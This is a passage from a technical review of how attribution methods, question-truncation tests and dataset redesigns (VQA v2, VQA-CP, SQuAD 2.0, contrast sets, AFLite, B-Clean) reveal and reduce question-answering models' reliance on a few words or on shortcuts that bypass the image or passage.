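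The two attributions add up to 1, the full difference between the output for the real question and the output for the empty one. This always holds for integrated gradients but not for simpler methods. *Leave-one-out* deletes one word at a time and records the drop in probability. It would give 1.0 to "colour" and 0.2 to "van", a total of 1.2, because it counts the 0.2 that requires both words once for each word. Using only the gradient at the real input can give too little credit instead. If the output rises from 0 to 1 and levels off before the real input is reached, the gradient there is zero, so a word that produced the whole rise gets no credit.

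A computer replaces the integral with a sum over small steps. With ten steps, the example gives 0.91 and 0.11, which add up to 1.02 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 percent of the correct value, and they recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is too far off.

The reference input also affects the result. Mudrakarta and colleagues used an empty question as the reference but kept the image, table or passage, so their attributions cover only what the question added. On the image questions, they left out cases where the network gave the same answer to the empty question, because there was no change of answer to explain. Their word ranking therefore omits the questions whose words mattered least.

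There is no single correct attribution method. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns all the credit to *x*₁, while the Shapley value, another well-founded method, splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that explanation methods are prone to disagree, which is another reason to test a ranking of question words by changing the words.

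### Questions about images

For questions about images, Mudrakarta and colleagues studied a network that chose among the 3,000 most common answers in the VQA training data. It scored 61.1 percent on the validation set. When asked how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building were, it correctly answered "very". Most words in the question had attributions near zero, and changing them did not change the answer. The network also answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were and how fast the bricks were speaking.

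The words that most often had the highest attribution were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". The network kept more than half of its original accuracy when every word except "color" was deleted from all questions. But it kept 44.3 percent of its original accuracy even when every question was empty, and most questions don't contain "color", so the deletion left most of them empty. The network's accuracy was about 27 percent with no words and a little over 30 percent with only "color".

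Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude from the empty-question result that the network relies largely on the image, which is the opposite of a question-only shortcut. When every question is empty, only the image differs between items, so any variation in the answers must come from the image. But the 27 percent score is weak support for their conclusion, because answering "yes" to every VQA question scores 29.66 percent without using the image. Settling the matter would require checking how much the network's answers to empty questions vary between images.

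Agrawal and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2016 with two other VQA networks. Adding the question to the image changed the answers about 40 percent more often than adding the image to the question. They concluded that the question influenced the answers more than the image did. The networks and tests differ, so the two conclusions don't strictly contradict each other, but neither study supports a general claim that VQA models of that period ignored the question.

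Mudrakarta and colleagues then replaced the subject of each question with a noun with consistently low attribution, such as "childhood", "copyrights" or "tweet". On average across ten such nouns, 75.6 percent of the originally correct answers stayed the same. This is direct evidence of overstability, since questions about a van and a childhood should rarely have the same answer. The figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose nouns the network barely responded to. Many of the new questions also have no right answer, and the network had not learned to decline to answer.

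### Questions about tables

The second model, Neural Programmer, answers questions about Wikipedia tables by turning each question into a short program, such as one that finds the row with the lowest score and prints the name in it. The model scored 33.5 percent on the validation set of WikiTableQuestions, which was then the best result for a model trained only on final answers.

The model reached more than half of that accuracy with only five vocabulary items: "many", "number", "after", "total" and a marker that the software adds when part of a question matches the table. The model also still received a separate input indicating which columns matched the question. This input may have carried information from the deleted words, so the number of words the model needed could be higher.

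When the question was empty, the model still produced a program, based only on the table. On average, 36.9 percent of the operations it chose for real questions matched this default program. For tables of Olympic medals, the default program left out the last row, which usually contains totals. This is sensible for such tables, but it gives a wrong answer when the last row is a country.

Some operations depended on words with almost no content. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered one operation, and without it the model gave a wrong answer. People often leave such words out when they type a search, but deleting them from the questions the model had answered correctly lowered its overall accuracy from 33.5 to 28.5 percent.

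The program could also be wrong when the answer was right. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the model selected the first row, which worked because the table listed the countries in order of gold medals. On altered tables from other researchers, the model's accuracy fell to 23 percent.

### Phrases that should make no difference

If general words such as "many" and "what" largely determine the answer, adding a meaningless phrase that contains them should cause errors. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote phrases from words with high attribution and control phrases from words with low attribution. The table shows accuracy with each phrase added to the start of the question. A dash means they did not report a result for that phrase and model.

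| Phrase added | Type | Images (%) | Tables (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.1 | 33.5 |
| "in not a lot of words" | High attribution | 35.5 | 20.6 |
| "in not many words" | High attribution | 32.5 | 15.6 |
| "what is the answer to" | High attribution | 31.7 | – |
| "if its all the same" | High attribution | – | 21.8 |
| "one way or another" | High attribution | – | 23.5 |
| "answer this for me" | Control | 49.8 | – |
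| "tell me" | Control | 51.3 | – |
| "please answer" | Control | – | 32.3 |

When the researchers combined the attacks, accuracy fell to 19 percent on images and 3.3 percent on tables. These are the paper's best-known figures, but a combined attack gives the model several chances to fail on each question. Combined control phrases also lowered accuracy, to 46.9 percent on images and 27.1 percent on tables. Comparing single phrases of the same length is fairer. The image network scored 32.5 percent with "in not many words" and 49.8 percent with "answer this for me", which also has four words. That 17-point difference is good evidence that the attributions identified words that influence the answers.

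These errors are the reverse of overstability, because the answer changes although the meaning does not. Both faults can have the same cause. Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, describes a different network that answered "yellow" when asked the colour of a fruit. It answered "1" when the same question began with "in not many words", and Halbe used attributions to trace the change to "many".

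### Predicting which misleading sentences fail

On SQuAD, Mudrakarta and colleagues used attributions to explain why only some of Jia and Liang's misleading sentences change a model's answer. They expected a sentence to fail if it left out a noun or adjective the model relied on in the question. When the question was who was Count of Melfi, adding "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not change the model's answer, but replacing "Bracco" with "Melfi" did.

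They tested the idea on 1,000 added sentences. The attack succeeded in changing a correct answer in 508 cases and failed in 492. Attacks failed 63 percent of the time when the added sentence lacked a high-attribution noun or adjective from the question, and 40 percent of the time when it contained one.

This is a correlation, and attribution may not explain it. A sentence that lacks an important noun usually shares fewer words with the question, so a model that matches words would be less likely to choose it regardless of attribution. A stronger test would remove either a high-attribution or a low-attribution noun from the same sentence and compare the results. The hand-edited examples come closer to this, but in three of the five the researchers also moved the sentence to the front of the passage.

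### Half-questions and first words

A simpler test, which needs no attributions, is to cut the question short and measure how much accuracy remains. In Agrawal and colleagues' half-question test, described earlier, the three VQA networks kept between 67 and 74 percent of their full accuracy. One network answered "2" when given only the words "How many", and its answer stayed the same as the rest of the question was added. The full question was about how many directions some benches faced, and the correct answer was 3.

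As with the "color" result, these percentages include what the model could score with no question. The simplest of the three networks scored 54 percent with the full question, about 37 percent with half of it and 24 percent with the image alone. The full question therefore added 30 points, and the first half supplied 13 of them, or a little over 40 percent. In general, the share of the question's contribution that survives is

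(*s*_short − *s*_empty) / (*s*_full − *s*_empty),

where the three scores are for the shortened, empty and full question. By this measure, the words in the second half contributed at least as much as those in the first, although Agrawal and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. The network had also never trained on half-questions, which may have lowered its score on them.

By the same calculation, the first word supplied 43 percent of the question's contribution for Sen and Saffari's BERT model on Natural Questions but only 5 percent on TriviaQA, where the model scored almost as well with no question as with one word.

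Cutting words from the end also makes it hard to separate a word's importance from its position, since English questions usually begin with the question word. Agrawal and colleagues therefore also deleted one class of words at a time. Deleting question words such as "what" and "how" changed the most answers, and deleting pronouns changed the fewest. On yes/no questions, deleting adjectives had the largest effect, probably because many of these questions ask about a property, such as whether a cup is empty.

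Sugawara and colleagues tested models from 2017 on twelve reading comprehension datasets, keeping only the first one, two or four words of each question. SQuAD and MCTest were discussed earlier, and the table gives results for seven more. Scores are F1 for NewsQA, TriviaQA and QAngaroo, ROUGE-L (another measure of overlap with the reference answer) for MS MARCO and NarrativeQA, and accuracy for RACE and MCScript.

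| Dataset | Average question length (words) | First word | First two | First four | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAngaroo | 3.6 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 49.1 | 49.3 |
| MS MARCO | 6.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 | 32.6 | 36.4 |
| NewsQA | 8.0 | 23.8 | 30.3 | 44.4 | 56.4 |
| NarrativeQA | 9.9 | 8.5 | 13.0 | 25.2 | 43.7 |
| TriviaQA | 19.0 | 12.5 | 18.5 | 25.0 | 49.3 |
| RACE (chance 25) | 11.5 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 38.4 | 42.7 |
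| MCScript (chance 50) | 7.8 | 70.9 | 71.1 | 73.7 | 75.5 |

QAngaroo appears to be the worst case partly because its questions are database entries, such as "country_of_citizenship" followed by "Henry VI of England". The first "word" states the whole relation, though the model evidently did not need to know which person the entry was about. Four words make up two thirds of an average MS MARCO question but only a fifth of an average TriviaQA question, so comparisons between datasets should use the fraction of the question kept as well as the number of words.

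The multiple-choice results are more worrying. Given only one word of each question, the model kept 64 percent of its above-chance accuracy on RACE and 82 percent on MCScript. Much of that accuracy may have come from matching the options to the passage, which doesn't require the question. Testing the same model with empty questions would show how much the single word contributed.

### The shortest question that keeps the answer

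A researcher can look for the few words in each question that are enough for a model to answer it correctly, rather than cutting every question at the same point. In *How much should you ask?*, Basaj, Rychalska and colleagues (2018) did this for DrQA, a SQuAD model. They scored each word's importance with LIME, an attribution method that deletes different combinations of words and fits a simple linear model to the results. They then removed words one by one, starting with the least important, and called the shortest version that DrQA still answered correctly the *root question*.

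Basaj and colleagues examined 800 questions, looking at those that DrQA had answered correctly. In 32 percent of cases the root question was a single word, and in 10 percent it had seven words or more. For example, "What type of rock is found at the Grand Canyon?" became "type", and the model still answered "sedimentary". They attribute this partly to SQuAD's short passages, which keep to one topic and may mention only one type of anything. They also scored generously, counting an answer as right if it contained at least one word of the reference answer.

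Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) developed a similar method, *input reduction*, in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. It keeps removing words of low importance as long as the model's answer stays the same, and it tries several orders of removal to find the shortest result. On average, it left 2.27 words of a SQuAD question and 2.30 words of a VQA question. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

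People could not answer most of the reduced questions. On a sample of questions that the models had answered correctly, human F1 on SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and human accuracy on VQA fell from 76.1 to 40.6 percent. They also had little preference between the reduced questions and ones shortened at random. The remaining words therefore did not summarize the original questions.

One SQuAD question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage gives one location for the Broncos and another for the Panthers. "Broncos" was the least important word as measured by the gradient, so the method removed it first. The model kept giving the right answer with about the same confidence, even though the question no longer had a definite answer. Leave-one-out would also have revealed this fault, by giving "Broncos" a low attribution. But leave-one-out can miss faults that appear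 only after several words have been removed, because the importance of the remaining words can change abruptly. In another question, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next.

The model may still have used more than two words of the full question. Feng and colleagues attribute these results to overconfidence, because ordinary training does not teach a model to be unsure about meaningless questions. To test this, they trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced questions. The average SQuAD question could then be shortened only to 4.97 words, more than twice the earlier length, while accuracy on complete questions changed little, from 77.4 to 78.0 percent. The length of the shortest question therefore depends partly on how a model handles fragments.

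Halbe's results on VizWiz also support this. VizWiz is a set of photographs and questions from blind people. Many of the questions have no answer, so models trained on it learn to respond "unanswerable". When Halbe replaced words in the questions with low-attribution words that changed the meaning, the models still mostly answered "unanswerable". With about half the words removed, the model Pythia gave that answer to 72 percent of questions, compared with 58 percent when the questions were complete.

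Halbe considers the models fairly robust in this respect, but they may have responded "unanswerable" to any unusual wording. Pythia called 97 percent of complete questions unanswerable when they began with the added phrase "in not many words what is the answer to". Its accuracy fell from 53 to 38 percent, close to the 35 percent it scored with empty questions. Researchers should therefore test a model that can decline to answer with both changes that make a question unanswerable and changes that keep its meaning.

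### What attention weights can show

Attention weights are easier to obtain than attributions because the model calculates them anyway. They show how much of the information at each position a layer passed on, but not what effect it had. Suppose a layer gives one word a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the information at those positions would raise an answer's score by 0.1 and 5 at full weight. The contributions are 0.09 and 0.5, so the word with the smaller weight matters more. By the later layers, each word's position also contains information from other words. Attention is also only one of the ways a word can affect a recurrent network's output, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out.

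Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the ranking of words by attention weight agreed with the rankings by gradient and leave-one-out score. For a recurrent network on the CNN questions, the average agreement was 0.20 with gradients and 0.16 with leave-one-out scores. It was between 0.11 and 0.31 on three bAbI tasks and around 0.4 on SNLI. Agreement with gradients was much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84, for models that processed each word separately before combining them. This fits the explanation that recurrent networks mix information between positions.

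In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept a trained network fixed and searched for different attention weights that gave nearly the same output. In a negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". An alternative set emphasised "was", and the output was still 0.01, meaning strongly negative. They argue that if both sets produce the same result, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

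Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the comparison with gradients but dispute the second experiment. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They had well over a hundred weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, so it is not surprising that they found alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

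They ran several tests on text classification. First they made all the attention weights equal. On two sets of news texts, this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, so the networks had not needed attention there and those datasets could not settle the dispute. They then trained a complete model to imitate the original's outputs while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. This often worked, though the weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's version.

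Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the original and alternative weights to a simple network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, it had an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words were useful for the task. This does not show that the original network's answer depended on those words, and they advise caution about treating attention as the only faithful account of a model's decision.

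They did not test question answering. They note that in Jain and Wallace's own results, shuffling the attention weights changed answers on the CNN dataset more than it changed the two-way classifications, so attention may be more informative there. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), later researchers argued that attention's value as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

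Attention weights can suggest which question words to test, but only changing a word and running the model again shows whether the answer depends on it. Deleting the word is an imperfect test, because accuracy may fall just because the model wasn't trained on incomplete questions. A better test replaces the word to make another normal question with a known answer. If a photograph shows a white plate and a blue van, changing "plate" to "van" in "What colour is the plate?" should change the answer from "white" to "blue".

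### Evidence from current models

Almost all of these results come from networks built before 2021, and there is little evidence on current models. Recent studies mostly cover one step of the procedure. The closest large test of deletion is the removal of nouns from natural language inference items described earlier, but it deletes a whole class of words without ranking them.

*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) studied attention in two Qwen-3.5 and two Gemma-3 models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, on mathematics and general questions. A leave-one-out search found words that strongly influenced the answer, and these received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention. But attention did not distinguish the words that misled a model from those it needed. Suppressing the 5 percent of words with the most attention lowered accuracy on average.

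Suppression helped when it was limited to words that the search and a further check by the model had marked as misleading. It cut the smallest Qwen model's errors on one set of arithmetic problems by 15.5 percent. Most of the suppressed words were connectives, pronouns, determiners and negations. This resembles the table model's reliance on words like "at", although these tasks involve no passage, table or image.

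*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports that neutralising a single content word in a question about a scientist, such as the person's field or an award, strongly shifted models' preference between the right answer and a wrong one. A few words can therefore have a large influence even when they are the words that should matter.

Recent tests of vision-language models change the wording of questions without calculating attributions. *PARC* (2025) found that 22 models performed better on rewordings than on changes that altered the expected answer, and that antonyms were among the most damaging changes to the text. Overstability would produce this result, but the models could also have found the new questions harder. Counting how often they repeated the old answer would distinguish the two explanations. *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025)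 added irrelevant details to questions and found that accuracy usually fell in the three models it tested. The cause is unknown, so the drop doesn't show that the added words acted as triggers, as they did in the VQA network that Mudrakarta and colleagues tested.

### When reliance on a few words inflates a score

A model that relies on a few words will score well on a benchmark where those words usually determine the answer. Its score is inflated if it fails on questions where the other words matter. Concentrated attributions, or a high score on shortened questions, are a reason to look for such failures but do not prove that they occur. A good model should also rely on a few words when they carry nearly all the meaning, as "capital" and "France" do in "What is the capital of France?"

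Feng and colleagues' extra training also shows that the number of words needed to keep an answer can double without any real change in the benchmark score. Mudrakarta and colleagues' results are stronger evidence of an inflated score, because the model lost about 10 of its 33.5 points when it had to answer from altered tables. However, the results don't show how much of that loss came from the few words that triggered the model's operations, since the model also used the order of the rows.

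To estimate the inflation, a researcher needs pairs of questions about the same source that differ in one important word and have different answers. Suppose a model answers 200 original questions correctly. On the edited versions, it gives the new correct answer to 60, repeats the old answer to 120 and gives another wrong answer to 20. The 120 repeated answers are overstable, and the model answered both questions correctly in 30 percent of these pairs.

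Not all of the remaining 70 percent is inflation, because some of the original answers were lucky guesses and some of the edited questions may be harder. The researcher should also reword the same 200 questions without changing their answers, and have people answer a sample of the edited questions. If the model still gets 180 of the reworded questions right and people find the edited questions no harder than the originals, most of the drop comes from the model not using the word that changed.

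## Changing the dataset so that the source is needed

Dataset builders can weaken a shortcut by adding items that break the pattern behind it, rearranging existing items, or deleting items that a model can answer without the source. All of these changes can lower a question-only score. But scores also fall when a benchmark becomes harder or noisier, so a lower question-only score alone doesn't prove that the change weakened the shortcut.

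### Two images for each question

VQA v2, the second version of the VQA dataset, pairs most questions with two photographs that have different answers. For the question "What colour is the plate?", the plate might be white in one photograph and blue in the other. A model given only the question must get at least one of the two wrong.

To find the second photograph, Goyal and colleagues used an image-recognition network to pick the 24 photographs most similar to the original. A crowd worker chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. This nearly doubled the dataset, to about 1.1 million combinations of question and image.

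A question-only network scored 48.2 percent when trained and tested on the original dataset and 43.0 percent on VQA v2. The best model with images fell only from 60.4 to 59.1 percent, so its lead over the question-only network grew from 12 to 16 points. Part of the increase came from the larger training set, since the lead was just under 15 points with about as much training data as before.

A score of 43 percent is still high for a dataset of balanced pairs. For 22 percent of questions, the workers found no suitable second photograph, often because the alternative was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. These questions stayed in the dataset with one photograph. Of every 100 original questions, 78 gained a second photograph, which makes 178 items. The best possible question-only model could get 100 of these right, or 56 percent, even without partial credit. In about 9 percent of cases,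 the new photograph also turned out to have the same answer as the old one. Reporting how often a model gets both items in a pair right would avoid much of this problem, because a question-only model can get both right only if the two answers match.

### Different answer patterns in training and testing

VQA v2 still has similar answer patterns in its training and test sets, so a model can use patterns learned in training to answer test questions. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed this similarity without collecting new data. Their dataset, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), groups questions that share their opening words and their answer, such as all "what colour is the" questions with the answer "white". Each group goes entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. They also tried to ensure that the words in the test questions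 and answers occur in the training set. In the first version, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

The table compares scores on VQA v2 with scores on the version of VQA-CP made from it. The researchers retrained each model for each dataset.

| Model | VQA v2 (%) | VQA-CP v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.1 | 8.8 |
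| Question-only network | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| Neural Module Network | 51.6 | 27.5 |
| Stacked Attention Network | 52.0 | 25.0 |
| Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling | 59.7 | 36.3 |

All the models relied on training patterns that no longer held. They may still have used the images, since a model that uses the image but falls back on the most common answer when unsure would also lose points.

The rearrangement created a new shortcut, because answers that are common in training tend to be rare in testing, and vice versa. Teney, Kafle and colleagues exploited this in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) with a program that counts how often each answer occurs with each question type in training, then guesses at random, favouring the rarest. It uses only the opening words of the question, without the image. On the test set it scored 83.3 percent on yes/no questions and 49.3 percent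 on questions with a number as the answer, higher than any published method in their comparison. It scored almost zero on the remaining questions, which have many possible answers.

Two common practices hid this problem. VQA-CP has no validation set, so most researchers chose their models' settings by looking at test scores. They also checked performance on ordinary data by retraining on VQA v2, where a method that reverses the training pattern has little to reverse. Teney and colleagues recommend holding out 8,000 training questions and testing the same trained model on both those questions and the test set. Their guessing program scored only 55.4 percent on the held-out yes/no questions. They also recommend concentrating on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number. A test set like VQA-CP is informative only if developers do not build its reversed pattern into their methods,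 and many of the training methods in the next section have that pattern built in.

### Questions that the source does not answer

Every question in the original SQuAD has an answer in its paragraph, so a model can return the phrase that fits best without checking whether it is correct. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. Crowd workers wrote up to five per paragraph. Each question had to refer to something in the paragraph and have a plausible wrong answer there. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty that the paragraph mentions but doesn't name, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. At seven minutes per paragraph and $10.50 an hour, the writing cost about $1.20 per paragraph.

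The best system tested had an F1 of 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, while the same design scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD and people scored 89.5 on SQuAD 2.0. A system that declined to answer every question would score 48.9. Unanswerable questions were much harder when people wrote them. The best F1 on the development set was 67.6 with human-written ones, 83.0 with questions taken from other paragraphs of the same article, and 89.6 with questions that a program made by swapping names, numbers and antonyms. Of 100 sampled questions that the writers had meant to be unanswerable, 7 had an answer.

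The writers also left cues. For example, Sen and Saffari found the words "never" and "n't" mostly in unanswerable questions. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) cites a 2019 analysis by Yatskar that found SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions generally easy to detect.

Recent image benchmarks have the same fault. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, trained small classifiers on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to predict whether a question was answerable. On MM-UPD, a classifier that received the question and options but no image was right 90 percent of the time. In another benchmark, TUBench, some questions are unanswerable because cells in a table were blanked out. A classifier that received only the image identified these with over 99 percent accuracy.

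For their benchmark, VAD-R, He and Chen started with 30,386 generated questions and used a question-only classifier to discard those whose answerability it could predict. This left 8,357. A second model checked the unanswerable ones against the images and accepted 926, which they combined with 926 answerable ones. A question-only classifier scored 48.2 percent on the resulting set, where chance is 50 percent. But this classifier and the one used for filtering relied on features from the same model, so a different model might still find cues in the questions. The final set also contains only 6 percent of the initial questions.

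Results on such a benchmark depend heavily on the prompt. Eight open models declined only 11.4 percent of VAD-R's unanswerable questions when prompted just to answer, but identified 78.0 percent of them when asked whether each question was answerable.

### Contrast sets

A *contrast set* is a small group of test items made by editing an existing one so that the correct answer usually changes. In one example, a passage describes Tom as an alcoholic, and "every other night" is a likely answer to how often he drinks. The edited passage says that he keeps very healthy habits, which makes that answer unlikely. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made such sets for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They recommend that a dataset's designers list the skills it should test, sample some test items and edit them to cover those skills. For many datasets,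 one person made about 1,000 edited items in roughly a week. Models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original test sets, by up to 25 percent.

Gardner and colleagues also report *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right. Even a model that uses no shortcuts can score low on this measure. If a model is right 80 percent of the time and its errors are unrelated, it will get every item right in only 41 percent (0.8⁴) of four-item sets. A fair comparison is the model's consistency on sets of the same size made of rewordings that keep the answer.

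Contrast sets can show that a model fails near a particular item, but a model that passes them might still fail on other similar edits. They also leave the training data unchanged. Gardner and colleagues deliberately supplied no contrast sets for training, because a model could learn patterns in the edits themselves.

### Questions written to defeat a model

Dataset builders can also ask people to write questions that a current model gets wrong. The writer sees the model's answer and keeps trying until the model fails, and other people check that the writer's answer is correct. ANLI used this method, and AdversarialQA applied it to reading comprehension. Many attempts produce nothing usable, so each question takes more work than an ordinary one.

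A test set made like this is unfair to the model that the writers worked against. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If the new set keeps only the 200 questions that A gets wrong, A scores 0 percent on it and B about 80 percent, although they are equally good. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of their editing for a similar reason. They think that even seeing a model's output while editing pushes the data towards that model's peculiarities.

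In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object more broadly that selecting items on which current models fail makes a test hard but does not make it valid. The selection can remove items that test skills the task requires but the models already have, which makes the dataset less varied. A high score on the remaining items would then be poor evidence that a system can do the whole task.

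The objection is strongest when a test consists only of selected items. A benchmark can mix them with ordinary questions and report separate scores. Using several models to select the questions, and replacing those models as better ones appear, also makes the questions less specific to one model's weaknesses. There is some evidence that the method removes cues that matter for other models too. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, when nouns were removed, large language models that played no part in building ANLI kept much less of their performance on ANLI than on MultiNLI. However, none of this ensures that the questions still cover the task. Checking that requires listing the skills involved and counting the questions that test each one.

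### Adversarial filtering

*Adversarial filtering* applies the same principle to items that already exist. The best-known algorithm is AFLite, from *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020). It works as follows:

1. Use a language model to turn each item into a list of numbers.
2. Split the items at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a simple classifier on the first and record its predictions on the second. Repeat this with many random splits.
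3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions in the rounds that held it out. An item held out 40 times and predicted correctly 36 times scores 0.9.
4. Delete a batch of the items with the highest scores, as long as they are above a set threshold.
5. Return to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when the dataset reaches its target size or too few items are above the threshold.

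The loop recalculates the scores because each deletion changes which remaining items are predictable. According to Brown and colleagues, repeated filtering worked better than a single pass in the original AFLite experiments, which also included a comparison with random subsets of the same size.

AFLite's classifiers usually receive the whole item, so an item can have a high score either because it contains a shortcut or because it is easy. Bowman and Dahl's objection therefore applies here too, but it is weaker when the classifier receives only part of the input. If a classifier can predict the answer without the passage or image, the item is suspect even if it otherwise tests an easy skill well.

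A filter also removes only the cues that its own model can find. HellaSwag was built with an earlier form of adversarial filtering, but Chandak and colleagues' newer classifier still found most of the right endings without the text.

### Deleting what models answer without the image

MMStar excluded candidate questions that language models answered correctly without the image, then selected the final questions by hand. MMMU-Pro began by removing the questions in MMMU that text-only models could answer.

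MMStar did well in the Test-set Stress-Test, while the leading models that Asadi and colleagues tested could still answer nearly half of MMMU-Pro without images. These results don't compare the two filters fairly, because the Test-set Stress-Test used a much weaker model. But they show that questions that have passed a filter may still be answerable without images by later models, which know more and may have seen the published questions in training.

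### Pruning VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues adapted AFLite's loop to classifiers that receive no image or video. Their *Iterative Bias Pruning* scores each question with the Test-set Stress-Test, deletes a batch of the highest-scoring questions and rescores the rest. It stops after a set number of deletions or when no remaining score is above a threshold.

They used hand-written rules instead to make VSI-Bench-Debiased, the repaired benchmark they released. One rule was based on how close an object's size was to the average for its kind, since a model can guess a typical size without the video. The rules deleted 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54 percent. The table compares the effect on LLaVA-Video-7B, after training on similar questions, with the effect of deleting the same number of questions in other ways. A dash means that only the difference is available.

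| Version of VSI-Bench | With video | Without video | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Random deletion | – | – | about 12.4 |
| Automatic pruning within each question type | – | – | 14.1–14.7 |
| Hand-written rules (VSI-Bench-Debiased) | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Random deletion leaves the difference almost unchanged, so the increase to 16.7 points comes from the choice of questions. The scores also imply that the model scored about 64 percent on the deleted questions with the video and 56 percent without it. The video therefore still added almost 9 points on those questions, so some of them were probably usable.

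The rules also changed what the benchmark tests. They removed 86 percent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2 percent of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues treat the result as a separate benchmark rather than a replacement for VSI-Bench. They did not repeat the Test-set Stress-Test on it, so it is unknown whether the deletions created new patterns. The benefit varied between models. For Cambrian-S, a video model built for spatial reasoning, the difference rose from 19.2 to 26.0 points, but for models with low no-video scores it hardly changed.

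Automatic pruning did not help on MMMU. After it deleted 100 of the 900 validation questions, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gain from images rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, which is within the range for random deletion. This fits the earlier finding that models answer MMMU questions mainly from knowledge.

### B-Clean and lucky guesses

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter, B-Clean, for comparing a fixed group of models on an existing benchmark. Each model first answers every question without the images. B-Clean deletes any question that at least one model got right, and the models then answer the remaining questions with the images. The table shows the results for three models.

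| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after (%) | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

B-Clean deleted between 74 and 77 percent of each benchmark, but guessing alone would account for much of this. Suppose that every question has four options and none can be answered without the image. If three models guess independently, the probability that all three are wrong is (3/4)³, or about 42 percent. B-Clean would delete the other 58 percent, although those questions are just as good as the ones it keeps. With five options it would delete 49 percent. The share grows with the number of models, reaching 94 percent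 for ten models and four options.

The real models did better than guessing, so luck doesn't fully explain their scores. But on MicroVQA, they mostly succeeded on different questions. The three models answered 44, 45 and 32 percent of the questions correctly without images. If each model's successes were independent of the others', B-Clean would delete 79 percent of the questions, close to the actual 77 percent. A fixed set of flawed questions that every model could answer would have caused much more overlap. The result fits better with models ruling out an option or two on many questions and then guessing.

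GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options. It could score this low because B-Clean had deleted every question it answered correctly without the image. If the model ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers, it would score zero, so 20 percent is no longer the right comparison. The shortfall is also small, since GPT-5.1 answered 37 of 240 questions correctly and fresh guesses would average 48, with a standard deviation of about 6. GPT-5.1 probably repeated some of its earlier wrong answers, but the remaining questions may also be unusually hard or have faulty answer keys.

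Removing lucky guesses can make a score more accurate. Suppose a model can read the image in 60 percent of four-option questions and otherwise repeats the guess it would make without the image. It would ordinarily score 70 percent. B-Clean removes the lucky guesses, which lowers its score to 60 percent, the share of questions on which it can read the image. But an equally good model that took no part in the cleaning would keep its lucky guesses and still score 70 percent. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with other models' scores.

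They also report that cleaning made GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swap places on two of the three benchmarks. Their final scores differed by only about 5 questions on MMMU-Pro and 10 on MedXpertQA-MM, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on all three before and after cleaning.

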